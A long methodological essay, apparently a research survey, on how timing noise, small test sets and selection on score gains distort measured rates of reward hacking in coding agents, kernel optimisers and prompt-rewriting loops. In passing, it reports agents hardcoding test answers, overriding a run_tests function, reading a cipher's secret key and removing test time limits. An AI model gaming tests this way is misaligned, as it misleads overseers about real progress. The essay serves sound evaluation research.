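| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |

With 1% timing noise, the best of 20 unchanged kernels has an average measured speedup of 1.019×, and the best of 100 has 1.025×. Going from 20 candidates to 100 adds much less than going from one to 20.

Some papers use the shortcut √(2 ln K) for the expected maximum, which is too high for these numbers of candidates. Hu and Tang note that it gives 1.67 for four candidates. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) applies it to a system that tries about 40 machine-learning models on a dataset and reports the best test score. The test scores have a standard error of 0.56 percentage points, so the shortcut predicts an inflation of 2.72 × 0.56 = 1.5 points, while the exact expected maximum gives 1.2. The paper warns that even the 0.56 is too large for this purpose. Still, on 78% of the datasets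 the predicted inflation was larger than the gap between this system and its best competitor.

A significance test is also a threshold, and the more changes a loop tests, the more likely it is that at least one with no real gain will pass. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), agents optimised kernels for an AI accelerator and accepted a change only after comparing it with the current version in 5 to 11 pairs of runs. The nominal error rate was 5%, but with so few pairs the test passes a change with no real gain 7–9% of the time. At 8%, a loop that tests 20 such changes has an 81% chance of accepting at least one. The loop also required a gain of at least 0.5%, which prevents some of these false positives.

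### The 1.02× rule with unchanged kernels

Suppose each run has 20 steps, speedups are averaged over three runs, and no kernel ever gets faster. What result would the 1.02× rule of Srikanth and colleagues give?

Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the 20 steps produces a working kernel exactly as fast as the original. The agent keeps the kernel with the best reading, and that reading is the reported score. Suppose also that the original's speed is known exactly and that the training measurement correctly shows no speedup. Then every pair of kernel and training context that passes 1.02× in isolation counts as a hack.

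| Timing noise | Average reading of the best of 20 | Pairs labelled as hacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1.009× | almost none |
| 0.75% | 1.014× | 1% |
| 1% | 1.019× | 32% |
| 1.25% | 1.023× | 81% |
| 1.5% | 1.028× | 97% |

At 1% noise, the rule labels about a third of the pairs (12 of 38) as hacking. Averaging three runs hardly helps, since a single run would label 37%. The average varies less than a single reading, but all three readings are the best of 20, so they all tend to be too high. Once the noise exceeds about 1.1%, the typical winner is above the threshold, and averaging more runs makes a false label more likely.

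As timing noise rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, the rule goes from almost never mislabelling an unchanged kernel to almost always mislabelling it. Chen retimed 53 KernelBench kernels, with 100 timed repetitions in each measurement, and found a median deviation of 0.6%. At that level the rule would produce almost no false labels. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* reran identical programs minutes apart and found that the fastest and slowest readings differed by a median of 0.5% for one kernel, 0.8% for another and 8.5% for a third. A single noise figure for a whole benchmark can therefore miss the kernels that are noisy enough to produce false labels.

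This example is an illustration, not a finding about AIDE², the system that Srikanth and colleagues tested. The 32% in the table matches their final agent's hack rate by coincidence, because the 1% noise level is just a round number. The assumptions are also unfavourable to the rule. If only 10 of the 20 steps produced a working kernel at the original's speed, the share at 1% noise would fall to about 9%. If someone timed the chosen kernels again before applying the rule, the share would fall below 0.1%. To judge a hack rate measured with this rule, a reader needs to know the timing noise for each kernel and whether the reported speedup comes from the same timing that the agent used to choose the kernel.

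### When the proxy rises and the true score falls

The signal of hacking that Wahi proposes, a rising proxy with falling task quality, applies to a system that changes over time. Let Ĵ be the system's expected proxy score and J its expected true score. A step from time t to t + 1 signals overoptimisation if

Ĵ(t + 1) > Ĵ(t) and J(t + 1) < J(t)

Noise can't trigger the criterion because it uses expected scores. But an experiment provides only measured scores, and if these are directly substituted for the expected ones, the noise floor returns.

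Suppose the system doesn't change. Noise still makes the measured proxy score rise in half of the steps and the measured true score fall in half, so a quarter of the steps meet the criterion. A run of 20 steps contains five such steps on average, and at least 94% of runs contain one or more. If the log keeps only the steps where the proxy score rose, half of the logged steps meet the criterion.

This can happen even during steady progress. If every step improves both scores by one standard deviation of the noise in a single score, 18% of the steps still show a rising proxy and a falling true score. At two standard deviations per step, 7% do.

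Comparisons over many steps are more informative. Liu and colleagues followed 31 sequences of program versions, most of which the agents had timed only once. Of 70 versions that followed another correct version, 36 were faster than the one before, about as many as expected by chance. Yet in 19 of the 31 sequences, the last version was more than 5% faster than the first.

A long decline in the true score is also better evidence of hacking than a single bad step, because a simple model of noise does not predict such a decline. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The one that applies here, called *regressional*, occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) model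 the proxy as the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the true reward falls short of what the proxy predicts but still rises whenever the proxy does. In their experiments the true reward rose and then fell, so they conclude that either the noise did not meet these assumptions or some other mechanism was involved.

There is an exception when nearly all proposed changes are harmful. Hu and Tang work out the case where every proposal does the same damage and the system draws new test items each round. Suppose each round has four proposals with independent errors, and each proposal is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise. In half of the rounds, at least one proposal looks like an improvement, and the system accepts it. The system therefore logs a gain for every accepted change while its real performance keeps falling, even though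 nothing has exploited the score. Wahi's criterion, applied to expected scores, would correctly find no signal of hacking, because the expected proxy score is falling too.

### Limits on what noise can explain

With thresholds of 1.0× on both tests, symmetric noise alone can't push the expected rate above 50%. In the workshop study, 78.5% of the kernel runs without self-critique counted as hacks. If noise made half of the runs with unchanged kernels count as hacks, then at most 43% of the runs can have been unchanged, even if every other run was a hack for some other reason. Noise would then account for at most 21.5 of the 78.5 percentage points. The 44.1% rate on contest problems is below 50%, so that rate alone doesn't rule out noise as the full explanation.

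The 50% ceiling doesn't always hold. Ties on the private test can raise the rate, because this rule counts them as hacks. If a study rounds training speed to the nearest percent and the noise is 0.5%, an unchanged kernel measures exactly 1.00× about 68% of the time and lower another 16%, so the rule labels about 84% of lucky public gains as hacks. One bad reading of the original's training speed can also shift every label for that workload in the same direction. If honest rewrites tend to slow training slightly, the rate can exceed 50% without any exploit, though that slowdown is a real effect, not noise.

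The 50% ceiling doesn't apply to the rule that half of the gain must survive. An unchanged kernel that scores 1.04× by luck must reach 1.02× in training to meet that rule, which happens less than half the time. So exceeding 50% is not in itself evidence against noise in the 55% that Srikanth and colleagues found for their starting agent.

The size of the gaps is stronger evidence. The three models in the workshop study had average hacking gaps between 0.70 and 0.96 on kernels. Timing noise would have to be about 28% for the best of 100 unchanged kernels to show an average speedup of 1.70×. None of the measurements above come close to that, so most of the gap must come from exploits or from legitimate speedups that don't carry over to training.

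An average gap doesn't show how many of the labels are right, because one very large gap can raise it. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel meant to replace negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel could return its input unchanged and still pass, and it scored a speedup of 374×. Among 43 tasks, a single gap of 30 would produce an average of 0.7 even if the other 42 were zero. The median gap among the runs labelled as hacks would show whether the typical label comes from a large gap or from one within the timing noise.

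## How the same selection can hide hacking

Counting only score gains, which creates a noise floor with an outcome label, can hide real hacking with a behaviour label. Runs that improved by luck still count as gains, so they lower the share of gains that are hacks. An example with known numbers of hacks and honest improvements shows by how much.

### Three groups of runs

Here is an invented set of 1,000 runs:

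| Group | Runs | True gain on the proxy score | Gain on the true objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hack | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Improve honestly | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Change nothing | 700 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a study counts any proxy score change above zero as a gain. If its measurements are exact, 300 runs show a gain and 100 of those are hacks, so the hacking rate among runs with a gain is 33%.

If both measured gains also have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, a run with a real gain of 10 still shows a positive gain 97.7% of the time, because 10 is two standard deviations above zero. An unchanged run shows a positive gain half the time.

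| Group | Runs with a proxy gain | Of these, no gain on the true objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hack | 100 × 0.977 = 98 | 98 × 0.5 = 49 |
| Improve honestly | 200 × 0.977 = 195 | 195 × 0.023 = 4 |
| Change nothing | 700 × 0.5 = 350 | 350 × 0.5 = 175 |
| All | 643 | 228 |

Even with a perfect behaviour label, the hacking rate among gains is 98/643, or 15%. This is less than half the correct figure because the 350 lucky runs more than double the denominator.

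With an outcome label, the rate is 228/643, or 35%. Only 49 of the 228 labelled runs are hacks, and 175 (77%) changed nothing, even though the overall rate looks about right. The other 49 hacks in the pool were not labelled because they happened to score above zero on the test of the true objective.

The 35% rate results from two large errors that nearly cancel. If only the proxy score were noisy, all 350 lucky runs would fail the exact test of the true objective, and the rate would be 70%. If only the test of the true objective were noisy, the pool would contain no lucky runs, the test would miss half of the hacks, and the rate would be 18%. These errors need not cancel in a real study. If the 100 hackers had instead left their programs unchanged, there would be no hacking, but the outcome label would still give a rate of 34%.

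With a threshold of zero, the behaviour label gives a rate of 15% even if the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.01. A higher threshold helps. With a standard deviation of 5, the rate is 23% at a threshold of 5 and 30% at a threshold of 10, but the threshold of 10 also excludes half of the hacks from the count. Searching makes the dilution worse. If each agent took five readings and kept the best, 97% of the unchanged runs would show a gain and the rate would drop to about 10%.

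Dividing by all runs avoids most of this bias, because luck doesn't affect the total number of runs. The 98 hacks are 9.8% of the 1,000 runs, close to the correct figure of 10%. This works only with a behaviour label, since the outcome label gives a joint rate of 23%, more than twice the share of runs that hacked.

### Exploits that fail

In the example, noise removes only two of the 100 hacks from the count, because each exploit is worth twice the noise's standard deviation. If an exploit were worth only 2.5 points, 31 of the 100 hacks would have a measured gain of zero or less. In real benchmarks, though, many more exploits go uncounted because they don't work.

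*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, is an extreme case. Of 1,300 attempts, 13.8% contained some action that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% the agent handed in work with a clear bypass of the checks. None of these earned any reward. A hacking rate among successful runs would therefore be zero, and a reader might conclude that the agents were honest when in fact the defences were good. (Even the 13.8% is a lower bound, since the audit can't find exploits that leave no trace.)

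*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at a much lower rate. Its 26 engineering tasks each take agents several hours. Language models read all 2,912 trials, and the researchers checked every counted finding by hand. They counted a hacking attempt even if the agent later reverted it or the environment blocked it. They found attempts in 38 trials, eight of which earned any reward. In seven trials, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special fast paths for the functions in the public tests, and all seven failed the hidden checks.

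Sometimes an agent knowingly cheats and still gains nothing. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a terminal, reports two clear hacks that both scored zero. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher, but it wrote a program that read the secret key directly. It called this cheating in its reasoning, then submitted the program.

Leaving failures out has a reasonable justification. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measure hacking on coding problems as the share of confirmed cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests. They argue that a solution that fails those tests has neither solved the task nor exploited the proxy, so it shows nothing about how the model obtains reward. If the denominator included all solutions, a model too weak to pass anything would have a hacking rate of zero and look trustworthy.

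That argument holds for identifying where the reward came from, but it is weaker for measuring how often a model tries to cheat, because a failed attempt is still evidence of trying. Leaving out failed attempts can change the count a lot. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in folders that also contained the test cases and the script that runs them, so an agent could copy the answers or edit the tests. The tests for nine problems reject some correct answers. On the other 145, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hardcoded answers three times. Two of those three programs still failed the visible tests because the agent had hardcoded only a few of the cases.

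Claude Code also submitted 30 heuristic solutions, which the researchers class as misaligned but not as blatant hacking. A typical one solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed guess for large ones. Twenty-four of the 30 failed the visible tests. Blatant hacks and heuristic solutions together made up 33 of the 145 submissions (23%), but only 7 of the 70 that passed the visible tests (10%). Gabor and colleagues conclude that a study meant to catch every illegitimate shortcut can't start by filtering for programs that pass.

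### Exploits that add nothing to the score

An exploit can also work but produce no gain if the agent would have scored as well without it. The SWE-bench Pro audit that Jain described found many runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 copied a known fix for a bug it could apparently have solved on its own.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) measures the effect directly in an environment built from LeetCode programming problems. The environment checks an answer by calling a function named run_tests. A model can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The paper calls any answer that defines or modifies this function an attempt. An attempt is a strict hack only if the answer passes because of the replacement and its solution is wrong, since a correct solution would have passed without the replacement.

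In one training set-up, between 90% and 99% of answers contained a hacking attempt, whether the problems were easy or hard. Yet strict hacking was about 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third of the problems than on the easiest third. The model overwrote the tests almost every time, but on easy problems it more often supplied a correct solution as well. Someone who saw only the outcome labels would wrongly conclude that the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

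The gap also appears where hacking is rarer. In another set-up, the researchers ran a stronger test on every passing answer during training and based the reward on the result. Late in training, about 20% of answers still contained a hacking attempt, but only about 10% were strict hacks. On the easiest third of the problems, attempts made up 9.6% of answers and strict hacks 0.17%, so an outcome label would miss more than 50 attempts for each one it caught. These attempts matter for training because a correct answer that includes overwriting still earns its reward, which can reinforce the overwriting.

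Gabor and colleagues describe a case of the same form, which they count as reward hacking because the agent tampered with the tests. Gemini removed the time limit from the script that runs the tests, but its program was correct and would have passed the original script.

Some definitions of reward hacking exclude hacks that don't raise the score. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a model as a hacking model only if training with a loophole gives it a higher reward than a model trained without one. It counts a response as a hack if the response earns the reward with the loophole and fails once the loophole is removed. When the loophole is a hint in the prompt, the paper uses a stricter test that replaces the hint with a wrong one. The two tests can give different results for a model that copies hints but can also do the maths. Such a model may solve the problem when the hint is removed,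 so the first test would miss the hack, but it copies the wrong answer when the hint is wrong, so the second test would detect it.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) labels an answer as containing an exploit if its code includes one, whether or not the exploit would work and whether or not the answer also tries to solve the problem. Separate categories cover a model that decides on an exploit but never puts it into the code, and one that only considers it. A study that applies this kind of label to all answers, not just those with score gains, catches the unnecessary overwriting.

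The starting point can hide exploits too. If the original program already contains a table of memorised test answers and the agent keeps it, the proxy score doesn't rise and the run isn't counted as a gain. In Cole and colleagues' benchmark, one task asks for a program that turns unfamiliar drawings into editable 3D models. The designers deliberately set its baseline at the score of a copied public model. In ten trials the agents wrote programs that returned such copies, and seven of those trials showed no gain over the baseline. This is a good way to remove the incentive to cheat, but a study that looked for hacks only among gains would have found three of the ten.

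Finally, a score at its maximum can't rise. In a follow-up experiment, Cole and colleagues gave agents one more hour to improve work from earlier runs. On a page-layout task, GPT-6.1 Sol's capped score on the provided cases was already at its maximum for all 48 starting solutions. The average score on the hidden cases still rose slightly, so the agents did change at least some of the solutions. A metric that required a gain on the provided cases would have missed everything they did in that hour, honest or not.

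### When both tests make the same mistake

The errors in the two tests, treated so far as independent, often share a cause in practice. For example, both tests may use the same unusually slow timing of the original program as their baseline. If the same language model is the judge in both tests, it can make the same mistake twice.

Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. If an unchanged run shows a proxy gain, the chance that it fails the test of the true objective is

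½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

This is one half when the errors are independent, one third at a correlation of 0.5, and zero when they are identical. In the three-group example, the outcome label's rate falls from 35% with independent errors to 26% at a correlation of 0.5 and 7% with identical errors, although the hacking is the same in all three cases. Half of the hacks are missed even when the errors are identical, because an exploit also appears to help the true objective whenever the shared error is positive.

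An exploit can also work on both tests. If the hackers in the example also gained 10 points on the second test, the outcome label would still give a hacking rate of 28%, but only two of the 182 labelled runs would be hacks. The other 180 would be labelled because of unlucky measurements.

Gabor and colleagues withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, from the agent. Across Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Labeling by outcome alone would count all 14 as hacks, but review found seven hacks, three heuristic solutions and four genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

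The researchers' tables list 14 hacks, of which the held-out tests exposed seven. Of the other seven, three failed the visible tests and four passed all the tests. Three of those four were on the problems with faulty tests, where copying the expected answer may be the only way to pass. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed all the tests. The visible and held-out cases came from the same collection, and in one problem that collection covered the possible inputs so poorly that a shortcut worked on both sets.

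The researchers found that the held-out tests added little beyond what a language model could detect by reading the submitted code. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as a judge flagged one legitimate solution as a hack and caught every hack the researchers knew of. They add that contest programs are probably much easier to judge than large codebases.

### When inspection is wrong

Other results support that caution. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running software systems and asked four language models to judge the same 2,272 runs for reward hacking. The share of runs flagged ranged from 15% to 68% across the judges. Most of this disagreement was about milder, suspicious behaviour. For clear exploits, the range was 0% to 3.2%. The judges agreed better on how to rank the runs by suspiciousness, so much of the difference may come from the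 threshold each one used for flagging a run. Khalifa and colleagues found moderate to substantial agreement between their own judge and human labels on coding problems.

False alarms distort the hack rate more when the pool contains many lucky runs, because there are more non-hacks to flag by mistake. In the three-group example, 545 of the 643 gains are not hacks. If inspection wrongly flags 5% of them, it adds 27 false hacks to the 98 real ones, and the rate rises from 15% to 19%. That is closer to the correct 33%, but only because the false alarms partly offset the selection error.

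The table shows whether each problem raises or lowers the hacking rate among gains. The effect of exploits dropping out of the pool is relative to a rate that includes them, and the effect of shared noise is relative to independent noise of the same size.

| Source of error | Outcome label | Behaviour label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy noise lifts unchanged runs above the baseline | too high if they then fail the second test | too low |
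| Proxy noise puts a working exploit below the baseline | too low | too low |
| Noise in the second test makes a hack look like an improvement | too low | no effect |
| Noise in the second test makes an honest improvement look like a failure | too high | no effect |
| The proxy and the second test share their noise | too low | no effect |
| An exploit works on both tests | too low | no effect if inspection finds it |
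| An exploit fails, adds nothing, is already in the baseline or meets a ceiling | too low | too low |
| Inspection misses an exploit | no effect | too low |
| Inspection flags an honest run | no effect | too high |

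## How large the effect is in language-model experiments

Experiments from 2026 measure the selection effect in real language-model systems. Most measure how much selection inflates a reported gain and don't count hacks. The exception is a small study of a Wordle-playing model, in which the author certified a case of reward hacking and then withdrew the claim when the result failed to replicate.

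### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In Hu and Tang's experiments, a model starts with a one-sentence instruction for itself, such as "Classify the question." In each round, it receives the current instruction and four inputs it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores every version on a small selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. It repeats this process on the same items for up to 20 rounds.

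The models sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) and solved school maths problems (GSM8K). Most runs used small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The proxy score was accuracy on the selection set. The researchers estimated true accuracy on 600 items not used in the selection, and in some runs they scored every candidate on those items.

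Most rewrites made the instruction worse, although on TREC at least 75% of the first rewrites were better than the one-sentence original. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of candidates beat the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task.

Hu and Tang tested how much of a winner's lead was real. They picked each round's best candidate on a random subset of the held-out items, then compared its lead over the round's average candidate on those items with its lead on the remaining items. With 16 selection items, the lead on the remaining items was 1% to 51% of the lead on the selection items. One item out of 16 is worth 6.25 percentage points, so a single lucky answer can decide a round.

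The share of the winner's lead that is real depends on how much the candidates' true effects differ. On Banking77, the true effects of the 7-billion-parameter model's rewrites had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. With 16 items, the reliability formula gives a real share of about 3% at most, so nearly all of the winner's lead is luck. On TREC, the standard deviation was 7 points or more, and much more of the lead was real. Across nine settings, the formula predicted the real share with an average error of 0.06.

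### Which predictions held up

Hu and Tang wrote down five predictions before their main experiment. In these runs, the model's examples of its own mistakes came from a separate pool. Its input never included the selection items, so it couldn't tailor an instruction to them.

Even so, with 16 items, the loops' final selection scores were 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A study that treated this difference as a hacking gap would report a large gap for a system that had no access to the test. As predicted, the gap shrank with more items, by about 15 points in three of the four combinations of model and task and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

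The other predictions did less well:

- **Larger selection sets should give larger real gains.** On TREC they did: the smaller model gained 13.7 points with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K there was no clear difference.
- **Loops with 16 items should damage accuracy on Banking77.** Three exploratory runs had lost an average of 5.4 points. Eight new runs lost 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.7, although their selection scores rose by 12.5 points.
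- **Stricter rules for accepting a change should beat simply keeping the best candidate.** A rule calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points lower on average. A rule that chose on half of the items and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points lower. Neither difference was significant over all settings.

The exploratory loss on Banking77 looked like overoptimisation because the proxy rose while the true score fell. It wasn't statistically significant at the time, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers ran more loops.

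Hu and Tang's counts also allow a rough test of outcome labels. Every accepted change has a measured gain, and they counted how many of these changes lowered held-out accuracy. If a hack is any change that raises the proxy and lowers the true score, the share that lowered accuracy is the hacking rate conditional on a measured gain. The table adds up the counts from the four settings for the loops that simply kept the best candidate.

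| Selection items | Accepted changes | Lowered held-out accuracy | Lowered it by at least 1.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 69 | 19 (28%) | 13 (19%) |
| 64 | 111 | 34 (31%) | 19 (17%) |
| 256 | 150 | 49 (33%) | 17 (11%) |

Hu and Tang don't call any of these changes hacks, and the setup offered little to exploit, since the scoring only checks whether the answer matches the correct one. An outcome label would still give a hacking rate of about 30%. Using more selection items lowers the share of larger losses but not this rate, probably because a larger set lets the loop accept many tiny improvements. The held-out score of a change is uncertain by 1.5 to 2 points, so the label is close to random for tiny changes.

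### Why later gains look less inflated

With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted in the first round exceeded their true gains by 9.1 points on average. The selection model predicted 9.0 points, using a separate pilot and the noise in each round's scores. The prediction was close on average but several points off in individual settings.

Changes accepted later, against an instruction that had already won on the same items, overstated the gain by 5.2 points. The model, which assumes new items each time, predicts 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest the overstatement was smaller probably because the current instruction had also won partly by luck. Its inflated score raises the bar for every challenger, which must be equally lucky or actually better to win. They call this possible mechanism *lock-in*.

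The smaller overstatements still add up. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. The measured gain from the original instruction to the final one includes all of this inflation from luck.

Drawing new items every round keeps luck in one round from carrying over to the next, but it didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Over three runs, the loop accepted twice as many changes with new items as with reused ones, but ended with a smaller real gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3.

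### Better starting points and prompt optimisers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so the researchers also ran a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a competent starting instruction. They also tested two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA revises an instruction by analysing failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 generates a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

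| System and task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Held-out, 256 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA from one sentence, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA from one sentence, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA from one sentence, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
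| GEPA from its own best program, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from its own best program, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 items, GEPA's reported gain was 38.8 points, but its real gain was 19.2, slightly less than half. A rule that requires at least half of the reported gain to be real would therefore label this average result a hack, while a rule that requires only some real gain would not.

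A larger validation set made GEPA's reported results more accurate but didn't make its programs better. Scoring each program on 256 items uses more of the budget, so GEPA can try fewer programs. In a longer comparison, it collected 91 programs with 16 validation items and only 9 with 256. MIPROv2 drew on nearly the same instructions with both set sizes, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

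These results concern the validation scores that the optimisers use to choose a program. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on them.

Hu and Tang recommend reporting the gain on held-out items. In their loops with 16 selection items, the reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average. Scoring the original and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed this average bias. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget.

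A single estimate of this kind was still off by about 6 points, which was also the average true gain. If the errors are normally distributed, a run with that true gain would show no gain on the 64 new items about 14% of the time, and labeling runs by outcome would then count it as a hack.

### Benchmarks with hundreds of items

Luck has less effect when there are more test items, and exactly what a study reports matters more. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. They used two search methods and four budgets, giving 176 combinations of model, subject, method and budget. Each search produced a shortlist of 6 or 10 prompts, which they scored on more than 1,000 questions that the search had not used.

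Researchers usually report the highest of these scores. An alternative, SIREN, randomly splits the questions in two. It uses one half to give each prompt a weight and the other half to calculate the weighted average score. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. It also estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions.

The choice of method often changed whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt. The researchers calculated a reference answer from a very large number of random splits. The highest score agreed with that answer in 109 of the 176 combinations, and SIREN agreed in 167. In one maths comparison, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt. Its best tuned prompt scored 21.4%, but SIREN gave 19.3%, slightly below the default.

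However, that reference uses SIREN's weighting, which barely favours the better prompts. A prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and the best prompt would beat it even without noise.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with its own target, which is the performance on new data of whatever that method would deploy. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right direction in 165 of the 176 combinations. Most of the changed conclusions therefore arise because the two methods report different quantities. With over 1,000 questions and at most ten candidates, luck added little.

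Public leaderboards have more candidates and often fewer tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score on each of 14 benchmarks depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark and measured how far the top model's score on each set exceeded its score on the full benchmark.

The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above one point on seven benchmarks. The two largest values were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2% in early 2026. Their estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

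Xu and colleagues checked the effect directly by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average. Selection alone caused this drop, because the split was random and the models' answers stayed the same. If a model lost that much between public and private tasks, an observer might suspect its developer of training on the public ones.

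### A hack that failed to replicate

In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the correct place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 blog post, describes a small language model trained to play with 156 possible words. The true score rewards solving the puzzle in fewer turns. The proxy score rewards coloured tiles, yellow more than green, so a player can raise it by collecting yellow tiles and delaying the solution.

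The author certified a model as a hacker if its proxy score rose and its true score fell compared with the starting model. Seven attempts to produce a hacker through reinforcement learning failed. The author then wrote a script that collected yellow tiles for four turns before trying to solve the puzzle, and trained the model to imitate it. This model was certified because its proxy score rose and its true score fell by 0.051, even though it solved more puzzles than before.

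The test was flawed because the same random number generator chose both the secret words and the model's moves. A model that took more turns used up more random numbers, so it got different words in later games. The author changed the test so that every model played the same 200 words. The certified model's weights were lost because an online drive was full, so the author trained two new models with the same recipe. Their true scores differed from the starting model's by −0.002 and +0.002. The author withdrew the certification and described it as a winner's curse.

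These scores were noisy. The post reports a true score of 0.297 for the starting model in one evaluation and 0.245 in a later one, although the model hadn't changed. That difference is as large as the supposed damage from hacking. The replication changed both the trained model and the test, so it can't show how much each contributed to the original result.

In this case, luck affected the true score, while the proxy gain was real and returned in both replications. Whether the retrained models count as hackers depends on the definition. If any proxy gain without a true gain counts as hacking, the model at −0.002 is a hacker and the one at +0.002 isn't. If models are labelled by their behaviour, both would probably count, because they learned from a script designed to exploit the proxy.

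The author used a new script that collected yellow tiles for slightly longer, to produce a larger effect, rather than retraining the same recipe until a model passed. The resulting model's true score fell by 0.038 on the shared words, and the author kept this certification. This drop is smaller than the one that vanished, but the test was less noisy. Repeating the run with identical settings gave identical results, which confirms that the calculation is reproducible but adds no evidence about whether the drop was due to luck. Training the model again with a different random seed would be a better check.

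### What carries over to kernels, unit tests and judges

An inflated gain doesn't always cause a run to be wrongly counted as a hack. If luck adds 13 points to a true gain of 20, the run still passes a test that requires any real improvement, but if the true gain is zero, the same 13 points may make the run count as a hack. Applying these results to a hacking rate therefore requires knowing both how large the noise is and how many runs have true gains near the threshold.

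Most of the luck in these studies comes from the choice of test items. If two versions give different results on a share *q* of the items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of roughly

√(*q* / number of items)

In Hu and Tang's experiments this was about 4 to 11 points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256.

**Kernel timing** has a different source of noise. An isolated speed test uses a fixed input, so the error comes from the machine, and repeating the measurement reduces it. The figure of 13 to 20 points and the finding that at most half of a winner's lead is real don't apply here. In KernelShift, for example, separate attempts at a kernel differed far more than repeated timings did, so almost all of a winner's lead would be real. The overstatement is still larger when there are more candidates, when they differ less and when most changes are harmful.

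**Unit tests** usually give the same result each time they run on the same program, so the element of chance is which tests the agent can see. The formula above applies if the visible tests are a random sample of all the tests, as when Gabor and colleagues randomly withheld 30% of them. It doesn't apply to SpecBench, whose hidden tests were designed to check combinations of features. Tests of the same feature also tend to pass or fail together, so 100 tests may contain much less information than 100 independent ones.

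An agent that can see the tests can also write code specifically for them. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the model was given mistakes from the selection set. With 16 items, the inflation in later rounds was 16.5 points, compared with 13.6 when the mistakes came from a separate pool, a difference within the uncertainty. This result may not apply to code, because a program can contain thousands of memorised answers and a short instruction has little room for them.

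Coding agents add another source of variation because they may write a different program each time. Hu and Tang saw milder variation even with random sampling off. When they scored the same GSM8K instruction in different runs, up to 9.8% of the answers changed between right and wrong, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. On the two classification tasks, at most 1.5% of answers changed. They note that long answers are the most sensitive to how the server groups requests. An agent's work is usually much longer than a maths solution, so its scores probably vary more, but Hu and Tang didn't test agents or code.

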